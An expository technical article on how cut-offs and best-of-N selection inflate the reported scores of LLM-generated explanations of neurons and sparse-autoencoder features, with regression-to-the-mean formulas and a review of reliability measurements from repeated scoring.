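# How score cut-offs inflate the reported quality of automatically scored explanations

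## How explanations are scored, and where filtering enters

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the individual parts of a neural network respond to. A language model such as GPT-2 splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token, where each number is the activity of one neuron. Some neurons are active on a recognisable kind of text, which a person can often name after looking through enough examples. But even an old model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers use a second language model to do the naming, and then use a language model to test whether each name fits.

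The test gives every explanation a score. Many studies report results only for explanations that reached some cut-off, or for the best of several attempts, so their average is higher than the average over everything they explained. Part of the increase is real, because filtering removes bad explanations, and the rest is luck in the scoring. The size of each part depends on what the score measures and on when in the process the study filters.

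### From examples to an explanation

Each explanation describes a feature. In the first studies, a feature was a single neuron, but most neurons are active in several quite different kinds of context, and no short description covers them all. Much of the later work therefore uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to represent a model's internal activity with a few active features out of many. An SAE can have millions of features, with only a few dozen active on any one token.

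To produce an explanation, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect passages in which the feature is active, and highlight the tokens where it is active. A second language model, the explainer, receives these passages and writes a sentence or so about what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. The explainer has no access to the computation that produces the activity, so the rule it infers depends on which passages it receives.

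For one of their features, an explainer given only the passages with the strongest activity described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, in settings from physical barriers to chemistry. When it was given passages from the feature's whole range of activity, its explanation included zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. So the feature probably responds to a string of letters at least as much as to a concept, and the narrower explanation was a fair summary of an unrepresentative sample. The broad explanation scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, while the narrow one scored 0.74 and 0.80.

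### What the scores measure

Those are two of the four scores in common use. In all four, a language model called the scorer works from the explanation, and the researchers compare the result with what the feature does.

| Score | The scorer's task | Range | Nominal chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activity on every token | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages in which the feature is active | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
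| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the active ones | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Generation | Write passages that make the feature active | 0 to 1 | None fixed; near 0 for rarely active features |

Simulation is the oldest. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it at OpenAI in May 2023, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. GPT-4 first received text on which a neuron of GPT-2 XL was highly active and wrote an explanation; The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Then GPT-4, now as the scorer, received the explanation and some text, without the true activity, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between prediction and truth, over all the tokens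 pooled together:

r = cov(a, â) / (sd(a) × sd(â))

Here a is the true activity and â is the predicted activity. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the score is still 1 if every predicted value is half the true value.

OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and published the explanations with their scores. It reported over 1,000 neurons (about one in 300) with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but said that "the vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the average for layer 10 as 0.147, and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an average of 0.160 over 400 neurons from the release. Both averages come from a fairly lenient test, which mixes random passages with those where the neuron is most active because a neuron may hardly be active in random text alone. Scores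 on random text alone were even lower. OpenAI also called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting", and researchers at Stanford later found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

Simulation is also expensive, since the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that the token-by-token version, the only one that works with most closed commercial models, costs roughly 30 times as much per feature as detection or fuzzing. Researchers therefore tend to run it on few passages, so chance affects each score more.

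Detection requires only one yes or no per passage. Paulo and colleagues' scorer prompt includes an example in which the explanation is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. Its five passages mention, in order, a tight end of the Patriots, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, the rules for advertising on videos, and a tackle and a guard. The correct answers are yes, no, no, no, yes. Suppose a scorer gets the others right but marks the defensive end passage yes, an easy mistake with that explanation. It has then classified both active passages and two of the three inactive ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83.

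In their real comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. With that many passages, the broad explanation of the buffer feature got 186 of 200 answers right and the narrow one got 148, a gap much too large to be due to chance. Other studies use far fewer passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used up to ten of each kind and reported the area under the curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. The fraction of correct answers and the area under the curve are both called the detection score, and chance is 0.5 for both, but they measure different things.

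Fuzzing applies the same test at the level of tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and has to decide whether the marks are in the right place. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, defines its fuzzing score on the page *eleuther_fuzz* as balanced accuracy over ten passages from each of ten levels of activity and 100 inactive passages with random tokens marked. The page also sets the scorer's temperature to 0.7, so the same scorer can answer the same item differently on a second run.

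The same explanation can score very differently on different metrics. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, an explanation about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identifies the right tokens but is too vague about the contexts. Another, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because it is easier to recognise a marked web address than to predict which part of it will be active. A cut-off of 0.8 would keep both explanations if applied to fuzzing, but would drop the one about verbs if applied to detection and the one about web addresses if applied to simulation.

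Chance levels also need care. When Paulo and colleagues gave features random explanations, the median fuzzing score was the expected 0.51, but a quarter of the scores were 0.57 or higher. Random guessing on 200 items would put that upper quartile at about 0.52, so some of the random explanations probably fitted their features a little by accident. Moreover, 0.5 is the right baseline only if the test items do not themselves reveal the answer. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, most active passages have their strongest activity exactly in the middle. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. The 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because the runs do not store the marks, and Chen had to rebuild them from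 the pipeline's code; with the marks in inactive passages placed at random, the rule gets 0.880. There is little sign that the language models exploited the position of the marks, but on items like these the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.838 cannot be credited to the explanation.

In generation scoring, a model writes new passages to match the explanation, and researchers run them through the original network. The score is the share of passages that activate the feature. The baseline is the rate at which unrelated text activates the feature, which is usually close to zero because most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of text.

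*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B model whose recorded maximum activity is about 80.6. The paper's explanation named the Dart programming language and its core library, and a passage that a model wrote from it raised the activity to 135.54. Neuronpedia's explanation was about coding syntax and web development in general, and a passage about HTML buttons produced 0. That explanation is not exactly wrong, and it might do tolerably on detection, where the inactive passages are mostly about other subjects. Generation, by contrast, can overrate an explanation that is too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "don't" could earn full marks on generation, because the test would never include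 a passage with "won't".

What counts as success also varies. When He and colleagues choose explanations to train their explainer on, they use the strongest activity that any generated passage produces. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, count any activity above zero as a success. They report a hit rate (the share of passages that succeed) and a coverage (the share of features that respond at least once). For one set of existing SAE labels, the hit rate was 36.6% and the coverage was 65.5%. Coverage in effect takes the best result from several tries, so adding tries can raise it but cannot lower it.

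### Where a filter can enter

Some filtering happens before any scoring, and it can remove many features. Researchers drop features that are never active in the test text, because these supply no examples to explain. In one large SAE for Gemma-2-9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the features in a layer were never active over 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. For the model Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 2,000 candidates to get about 250 active features, and requiring ten active passages instead of one would have roughly halved that number. Because an activity filter doesn't use the scores, it can't favour explanations that scored well by luck, but it does change which features the average covers. If rare features are harder to explain than common ones, leaving them out raises the mean, and the higher mean is accurate only for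 common features.

A cut-off on the score itself, by contrast, selects partly on noise. The measured score depends on the quality of the explanation, but also on chance, through which passages were in the test and how the scorer answered. If two explanations are equally good and just below the cut-off in quality, the one whose test happened to favor it passes. Paulo and colleagues correctly point out that inexpensive scoring makes bad explanations easy to filter out, which is useful. But if a study then averages the scores of the explanations that passed, the average tends to overstate their quality, because the same scores were used to select them.

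Three numbers describe the effect of such a cut-off: the retained share (the fraction of explained features that pass), the retained mean (the average score of those that pass) and the full-sample mean (the average score of all explained features). For a cut-off of 0.8 on OpenAI's release, the retained share is about 0.3%. The retained mean is at least 0.8 because the cut-off removes every lower score. The full-sample mean is probably near the 0.16 that Chen found.

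Researchers can also filter on a second rating that measures something other than the score they report. As OpenAI's remark about uninteresting neurons suggests, a feature that is active on full stops can have an excellent explanation that nobody needs, and a filter on "interestingness" would remove it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a judge model to rate features from 1 to 5 on how consistent their activity is and how specific the explanation is. If the errors in such a rating were unrelated to the errors in the main score, the filter would not favour explanations that scored well by chance. This is doubtful, because the judge works from the explanation and a set of active passages, which is much of what a detection scorer gets. If both use the same passages, an explanation that fits them by accident is likely to get both a higher rating and a higher score.

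Best-of-N selects among explanations but keeps every feature. The explainer writes N candidates for each feature, and the researchers keep the one that scores highest. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes existing methods as relying either on a single attempt or on this kind of sampling. Passages from the whole range of activity gave the better explanation of the buffer feature, but for a feature about food they led to a muddled explanation about prepositions and articles, with a detection score of 0.54, while the strongest passages alone led to a score of 0.89. Since neither method is always better, it is sensible to try both and keep the better explanation. However, the highest of N scores is, on average, inflated by luck, and because the retained share of features is 100%, readers can't tell from the number of features that any selection took place.

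Pepper and colleagues dealt with this by choosing among six candidates with one random seed for the scorer and reporting results with another. In one comparison, six identical copies of an existing label had a hit rate of 36.6%, while the label and five paraphrases of it reached 41.1%. Identical copies can differ in score only by luck, and scoring the chosen one again with the second seed removes that advantage. The 4.5-point difference should therefore be a real gain from having different wordings to choose from.

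### Two questions for one average

Somebody choosing between two explainers, or between two kinds of SAE, needs to know how good an explanation to expect for a randomly chosen feature, and only the full-sample mean measures this. Somebody building a searchable catalogue of features, who plans to hide every explanation below a cut-off, needs to know how good the remaining explanations are. The retained mean measures that, but they also need the retained share, since a catalogue with excellent entries for only 0.3% of the features is of little use.

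Both questions are legitimate, but it is an error to answer the question about the method in general with the mean score of the retained explanations. OpenAI avoided this error in 2023 because its announcement reported the thousand good explanations alongside a plain statement that most explanations were poor. Without that statement, "GPT-4's explanations score 0.8 or more" would still be true of the neurons it refers to, but readers could not tell from the figure that it left out the other 99.7%.

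Best-of-N selection is harder to separate from the method itself. If a method always writes six candidate explanations and keeps the best one, the selection is part of the method. The average score over all features then describes the method in general, provided that the competing method also got six attempts and the chosen explanations were rescored on fresh text. Rescoring also matters for the catalogue, because some of its explanations passed the cut-off by luck, which won't carry over to the new text where people use them.

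## Theory: what a cut-off does to an average

The average score of the retained explanations falls when they are scored again on new passages. The size of the drop depends on a few numbers, and a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate it if scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Real scores are not exactly normal, but the normal case shows where the drop comes from and roughly how large it can be.

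### A lasting score plus noise

The measured score x of an explanation has two parts:

x = t + e

Here t is the lasting score, the average the explanation would get over a very large number of scorings, and e is noise, the difference between one scoring and that average. Noise averages out to zero by definition, so the full-sample mean is about right however noisy the scoring is. A problem arises only when a study uses x to choose which explanations to average.

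Let the measured scores have mean m and standard deviation s. If noise is unrelated to the lasting score, the two variances add up to s², and reliability is the lasting part's share of the total:

r = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

The reliability r equals the correlation between two independent scorings of the same explanations, so a study can estimate it by scoring everything twice. (This r is different from the r of simulation scoring.) Van der Ben and colleagues, who define reliability the same way, measured values from about zero to above 0.9, depending on the metric and on what they changed between scorings.

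For detection, the number of passages gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect. If a scorer has a 65% chance of being right on each of 20 passages, the fraction it gets right has a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20), or 0.107, from chance alone. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, about half of their variance is noise, so reliability is about 0.5. With 200 passages per feature, the noise falls to 0.034 and reliability rises to about 0.9. These reliability estimates are probably optimistic because they treat the answers as independent, and a scorer that judges several passages in one prompt may get them right or wrong together.

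### From the cut-off to two averages

The next step is to express the cut-off c as a number of standard deviations above the mean:

z = (c − m) / s

The retained share is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below z. The retained mean is the average over the upper tail alone. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the integral of u × φ(u) from z upwards is simply φ(z), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Dividing by the size of the tail gives its average:

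L(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Back on the scale of the scores, this becomes

retained mean = m + s × L(z)

The formula does not include reliability, so two studies with the same m, s and c will report the same retained mean even if one study's scores are almost entirely due to luck.

Reliability matters once the question is what a measured score says about the lasting score. When both parts are normal, the expected lasting score of an explanation that measured x is

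m + r × (x − m)

Quality and luck have usually both contributed to a high score, on average in proportion to their shares of the variance. With a reliability of 0.5, an explanation that measured 0.20 above the mean is therefore, on average, only 0.10 above it in lasting terms. Averaging over all the explanations that passed gives

mean on fresh scoring = m + r × s × L(z)

The cut-off raises the reported average by s × L(z), of which r × s × L(z) is real and (1 − r) × s × L(z) is noise. The real part arises because the explanations that passed are better, on average, than those that failed. The noise part disappears when the explanations that passed are scored afresh.

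In this model, a stricter cut-off increases both parts by the same factor. It therefore selects better explanations, but it also makes the reported average overstate their quality by more.

### One study, four reliabilities

Suppose the full-sample mean is 0.65, the standard deviation is 0.15 and the cut-off is 0.80. These values are plausible because van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores for Apertus-8B on the Pile, a large public collection of text, had a mean of 0.694 and a standard deviation of 0.146. The cut-off is one standard deviation above the mean, so z = 1 and 15.9% of the explanations pass. L(1) is 0.242 / 0.159, or 1.525, so the retained mean is 0.65 + 0.15 × 1.525, or 0.879.

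| Reliability | Reported retained mean | Mean on fresh scoring | Real part of the rise | Noise part | Retained explanations with a lasting score of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.229 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.879 | 0.833 | 0.183 | 0.046 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.764 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.879 | 0.696 | 0.046 | 0.183 | 5% |

With a reliability of 0.5 or 0.2, the selected explanations average below the cut-off when scored again, although each scored at least 0.80 the first time. This happens whenever reliability is below z / L(z), which is 0.66 here and 0.84 for a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean.

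At a reliability of 0.5, two thirds of the retained explanations have a lasting score below 0.80. The cut-off also discards about a third of the explanations whose lasting score is 0.80 or more, because their measured scores fell below it by chance. An explanation needs a measured score of 0.95 to have an expected lasting score of 0.80. At a reliability of 0.2 it would need 1.40, which is off the scale, so a single scoring could never justify expecting a lasting score of 0.80.

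### Reducing the noise

Linden (2013) discusses a similar problem in medicine in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, and suggests taking several measurements and selecting on their average. Linden notes that averaging n measurements divides the noise variance by n. If the study above has a reliability of 0.5 and averages four independent scorings of each explanation, reliability rises to 0.8. The standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.119 because there is less noise, and only 10% of the explanations now reach 0.80. Their reported mean is 0.856, down from 0.879, even though the retained explanations are better on average. On fresh scoring, their mean is 0.815 instead of 0.764.

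Less noise usually improves the retained set, though not always. Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that if the retained share is fixed, say at the best tenth, less noise never lowers the selected group's true mean or the fraction of the group that exceeds any given quality. Their proof needs no assumption about the distribution and holds even if the noise depends on the true value.

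If the cut-off is fixed, the retained share changes with the noise, and more noise can raise the true mean of the selected group. With normal noise that is unrelated to quality, this happens only if the cut-off is so lenient that more than about 80% of explanations would pass without any noise. Such a cut-off is well below the mean, so noise pushes out more explanations than it lets in. Many of those pushed out have a true quality only just above the cut-off, so removing them raises the average.

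The effect is tiny, though. For a cut-off that would keep 85% of explanations without noise, Lu and Smits's formula gives a maximum gain of about 0.01 standard deviations of true quality. The noisier selection is also worse by their other measure, which counts every wrong inclusion and exclusion, weighted by its distance from the cut-off. A study that keeps 16% of its explanations uses a much stricter cut-off, where noise can only make the retained set worse.

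### Regression to the mean

The fall in the average when the selected explanations are scored afresh is an instance of regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the nineteenth century. He found that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than themselves, while short parents have taller ones. Linden gives a more recent example, from health plan members with chronic illnesses. The most expensive fifth of the members cost about $20,000 to $27,000 each in one year, depending on the illness, and about $7,000 to $10,000 in the next. The least expensive fifth went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. The plan had no programme for these illnesses in either year, but if it had enrolled the expensive members in one, the programme would have seemed very effective.

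The same mistake is easy to make with explanations. If a study rewrites only its low-scoring explanations and scores them again, their average will rise even if the rewriting didn't improve them.

Linden used the same formulas and checked them by simulation. In a population of 10,000 with mean costs of $5,000 and a correlation of 0.25 between two measurements, costs in the most expensive fifth fell by $1,417.67 on average, and the formula gave $1,417.55. With a correlation of 0.75, the fall was about $473 by either method.

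Regression to the mean still occurs if the first and second sets of measurements swap places, as *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* points out in discussing how to check measurements of gene activity with a second laboratory method. Explanations chosen for their high scores on the second run would have lower scores, on average, on the first. So a drop in scores on fresh scoring doesn't show that the scorer has become stricter or that the new passages are harder.

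The effect also does not require a normal distribution, though normality affects the size of the fall. The fall requires little more than an imperfect correlation between the two measurements. *Regressive research*, a critique of studies of unconscious mental processes, illustrates the effect with 200 simulated participants whose two measures correlate at 0.28, and argues that the reasoning is general.

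### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the error in a first measurement that corresponds to regression to the mean in the second. The score that got an explanation selected is, on average, too high. Medicine and psychology have long had this problem because journals tend to publish results that pass a cut-off for statistical significance. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that such a filter leads to overestimated effect sizes. The relative overestimate is greater when a study has less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting the effect. Below 50% power, the usual confidence interval also contains the true value less often than it should. Similarly, error bars around a retained mean show how much the retained scores vary but don't account for how the study selected them.

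The term has more than one meaning. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, distinguishes three quantities. Suppose two explanations of the same feature have lasting scores of 0.70 and 0.75, and the worse one wins with a measured score of 0.85. That is 0.15 above its own lasting score and 0.10 above the better explanation's lasting score. The difference, 0.05, is the regret, which is the quality lost by choosing the worse explanation. For a reported average, the relevant number is the 0.15, which fresh scoring would reveal. The regret matters more to a researcher who only wants the best available explanation, whatever its score.

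Luck has the most influence when most candidates are not good enough. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. They consider changes that lower the true score by one standard deviation of the noise. The measurement error averages zero over all such changes, but the system accepts only those that appear to help. Among these, the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so a harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a standard deviation. The 1.53 is L(1) again. Similarly, an explanation with a lasting score of 0.70 and noise of 0.10 passes a cut-off of 0.80 about 16% of the time, and its average score when it passes is 0.85.

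Hu and Tang also measured the overstatement in real systems, by scoring the selected instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the systems selected on 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, the scores were 1 to 5 points too high. These numbers do not carry over directly to explanations, because the systems used the same questions for up to 20 rounds, so luck from one round could persist into the next.

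First-round decisions are closer to a single cut-off, and the theory's predictions for them were close on average. For 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points and the observed value was 9.1. For 64 questions, it predicted 3.8 and the observed value was 3.2. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. In one, the theory predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, though that figure was based on only a few decisions.

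### Keeping the best of several

Best-of-N selection has no fixed cut-off, but the chosen candidate has to beat the others, which has a similar effect. Suppose an explainer writes six equally good explanations of a feature, so their scores differ only by noise. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen, so each extra candidate adds less than the one before.

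In the example with a reliability of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.106. Choosing the highest-scoring of six equally good candidates for every feature would raise the reported mean from 0.65 to 0.78 by luck alone. If the study then applied the cut-off of 0.80, about 45% of the features would pass instead of 16%, although no explanation would be better.

Candidates usually do differ in quality, and then part of the gain is real. Hu and Tang's first proposition splits it in the same proportions as before:

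- real gain = r × (standard deviation of the candidates' scores) × (expected maximum)
- overstatement = (1 − r) × (standard deviation of the candidates' scores) × (expected maximum)

But r is now the reliability of differences between candidates for the same feature, which can be much lower than the reliability of differences between features. Some features are easy to explain and some are nearly impossible, while six descriptions of the same feature by the same model may be very similar. If the candidates' lasting scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has one of 0.10, r is only 0.2. The best of six then appears to gain 0.14, of which 0.03 is real. So scores that rank features reliably may still be poor at choosing between candidates.

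Testing all the candidates on the same passages helps, because an unusually easy passage then raises every candidate's score and gives none of them an advantage. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared shared and separate questions for eight configurations of a language model on a benchmark of exam questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was 3.09 points above the true score of the best configuration. When each configuration answered its own eight of the 64 questions, the excess was 18.87 points. Part of the difference arises because eight questions are a noisier test than 64, but for a given number of questions, sharing them was better in every comparison precise enough to be conclusive.

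Viakhirev and colleagues' main result concerns how bad the winner's curse can get if the noise is not normal. They prove that for M candidates with independent noise, the expected maximum of the noise is at most

√((M − 1) / (2M)) × √V

where V is the sum of the candidates' noise variances. For six candidates with equal variances, this comes to 1.58 standard deviations, compared with 1.27 for normal noise. If the noise may have positive or zero correlations between candidates, the limit is 2.04, and if it may have any correlations at all, 2.24. The limits hold for any shape of distribution, and they are sharp, meaning that some distribution reaches each of them. For a handful of independently scored candidates, then, the normal formula cannot understate the luck by very much.

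### Scores with a ceiling and a long tail

The normal model can overstate the luck considerably, because a normal distribution has no upper limit but a detection score cannot exceed 1. In the worked example, the model puts about 1% of all explanations above 1, and these make up 6% of the explanations that pass. With a cut-off of 0.95, the model would predict a retained mean of 1.006, which is impossible.

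Noise also shrinks as true accuracy approaches 100%. The counting formula gives a score from 20 passages a noise of 0.107 if the true accuracy is 0.65, but only 0.049 if it is 0.95. The explanations with the highest lasting scores are therefore measured more precisely, and a single reliability for the whole sample understates how reliable their scores are. Viakhirev and colleagues tested three sets of candidates that were all more than 95% accurate, with eight questions for each candidate. A normal model predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4.

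Skewed scores can also cause the opposite error, where the formulas predict too little regression. Linden applied them to a survey of physical health in which most people scored high and a minority scored very low. The 34 people below the cut-off gained 8.28 points on the second survey without any treatment, while the formula predicted 3.38. Some of the gap may have been real improvement, because the people above the cut-off did not fall as pure regression would require. Still, a long tail contains more extreme values than a normal curve allows for. OpenAI's neuron scores are mostly low, so their long tail is at the top, among the scores a cut-off keeps. Hu and Tang also found that when a few candidates were far from the rest, the normal model overestimated reliability and so underestimated how much of a winner's lead was luck.

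The definitions of the two parts hold for any distribution. The noise part is the retained mean minus the mean of the same explanations when they are scored afresh, and a study can measure it directly. The formulas are for cases where nobody has rescored the explanations, and they are most reliable when the cut-off is moderate and few scores are close to 1.

### Errors that repeat

Fresh scoring removes only errors that change from one scoring to the next. If a scorer always gives long explanations too much credit, the extra credit is part of the lasting score t, and rescoring will not reveal it. Van der Ben and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that they study reliability (whether scores are consistent) and not validity (whether scores measure what they should).

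Chen gives an example of a questionable score that is still consistent. One scorer had an average simulation score of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages, where the strongest activity is usually in the middle, and 0.331 on passages cut at random positions. Two halves of the same set ranked the features almost identically, with correlations of 0.925 and 0.888. Rescoring on more stored passages would therefore have confirmed an average that was 0.147 higher than the average on randomly cut passages. The position of the activity may not have caused the difference, because the two sets also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive passages.

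Reusing passages can also make a lucky score persist when an explanation is scored again. Chen found that EleutherAI's scoring software resets its random seed before each draw, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature. An explanation that fits those ten passages by chance will have the same advantage each time the program runs with that seed. Fresh scoring therefore has to use passages that were not shown to the explainer or used in the first test.

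An error that a scorer repeats may not change which explanations score highest. Chen's two sets ranked the features fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.732, and a preplanned test did not show that the position of the activity had distorted the ranking. But with a fixed cut-off, the level of the scores matters as well as their order. If a scorer added 0.05 to every score in the worked example, the share of explanations reaching 0.80 would rise from 16% to 25%, and rescoring with the same scorer would not reveal the error.

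## Repeated measurement: do high scorers stay high?

The reliabilities in the worked example were assumed, but Van der Ben and colleagues measured real ones by scoring the same features several times and changing one part of the procedure at a time. The features came from the language models Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times its size. They aimed for about 250 active features per condition, though the draw experiment had 239 for Pythia and 159 for Apertus. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

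They made four kinds of change:

- Corpus: the passages came from the Pile, from C4 (another collection of web text), from Wikipedia or from source code on GitHub.
- Draw: for each of five draws, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 with the strongest activity.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini each wrote an explanation from the same passages.
- Paraphrase: a model reworded each explanation three times, and the scorer tested all the versions on the same passages.

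Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a fourth metric, purity. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation's concept, and purity is high if the feature is most active on the passages that express it.

They measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the reliability r defined earlier and counts any change in a feature's score between conditions as noise. A value of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time. A value of 0 means two scores of one feature are no more alike than the scores of two different features. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

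| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
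| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Paraphrasing had little effect on simulation and detection. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have inflated the result, but with GPT-4o-mini writing them, the values for Pythia were still 0.80 and 0.87. A new draw, by contrast, gave poor reliability for every metric on both models.

Fuzzing did better than the other metrics when new passages were drawn but, oddly, worse under paraphrasing, which leaves the passages unchanged. Its average score on Pythia was only about 0.54, close to chance, so there may have been few real differences between features for it to detect.

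### Stable averages, unstable rankings

Individual detection scores varied much more across the five draws than their average did. The average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus, so a researcher who ran the procedure twice and compared only the averages would conclude that it was highly reproducible.

To see whether the same features score highest each time, van der Ben and colleagues compared the lists of the ten highest-scoring features from the two draws in each pair. They calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and then divided it by the index for two random lists. The result is the top-k Jaccard lift, where k is the length of each list. A lift of 1 means the overlap is no greater than expected by chance.

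For detection, the lift under a new draw was 2.1 on Pythia, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.2, and 1.0 on Apertus. On Pythia, two lists of ten shared roughly one feature, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance. Simulation had lifts of 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. Under paraphrasing, detection's lift on Pythia was 43, or about nine shared features out of ten.

A study could therefore report an impressive average for its ten best features, and a second draw would give a similar average for ten almost entirely different features. Ties probably contribute to this. Every detection score in the paper's examples is a multiple of 0.05, as expected from yes-or-no answers on 20 passages. Many features must therefore have equal scores, and which of them make the top ten is arbitrary.

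### When a whole draw shifts

The average simulation score varied widely across the five draws on Pythia, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If chance affected each feature independently, an average over 239 features would vary by only about 0.02, so these differences must have another cause. The averages on Apertus followed almost the same sequence (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13), which suggests a cause common to both runs, perhaps a random seed that fixed the order of the passages. Purity also rose and fell together on the two models.

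Such shifts can greatly change how many features pass a fixed cut-off. If the scores were normally distributed, a simulation-score cut-off of 0.5 would keep about 54% of Pythia's features in the third draw and 0.3% in the fifth.

They also distort the intraclass correlation. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret simulation's negative value as rankings "less consistent than chance", but a share of variance cannot really be negative. As Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*, a negative value is simply a bad estimate. They also show that the version of the formula used for the draws is misleading when whole sets of measurements shift up or down. In that case it estimates

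(B − S/k) / (B + S + E − S/k)

where B is the variance between features, S is the variance of the shifts, E is the remaining noise and k is the number of draws. With large shifts, the result can be negative even if some features really are better explained than others.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough correction for the shifts, which gives simulation a reliability of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Those values are still very low, but the ranking is slightly better than chance. Detection's 0.18 needs no correction because its averages hardly changed.

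### What a reliability of 0.18 does to a retained mean

In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.80 raised the reported mean by 0.229, from 0.65 to 0.879. If the selected explanations were scored again, then under the theory's formula a reliability of 0.18 would give a mean of 0.65 + 0.18 × 0.229, or 0.69. More than four fifths of the rise would therefore be luck. With the reliability of 0.07 from Apertus, the mean would be 0.67.

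This calculation combines numbers from two experiments, though. The example's standard deviation of 0.15 is close to that of the Apertus scores in the corpus experiment, but detection scores in the draw experiment had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. Reliability depends on both the noise and how much the features differ. If the noise were as small as in the draw experiment and real differences between features accounted for the rest of the wider spread, reliability would be about 0.89 and the mean on fresh scoring would be 0.85.

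For Apertus, detection had a reliability of 0.41 across corpora but only 0.07 across draws from a single corpus. Changing the corpus also changes the passages, so it should disturb the scores at least as much as a new draw does. The most likely reason for the higher reliability is that scores in the corpus experiment were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. It is unclear how much of that spread reflects lasting differences between features.

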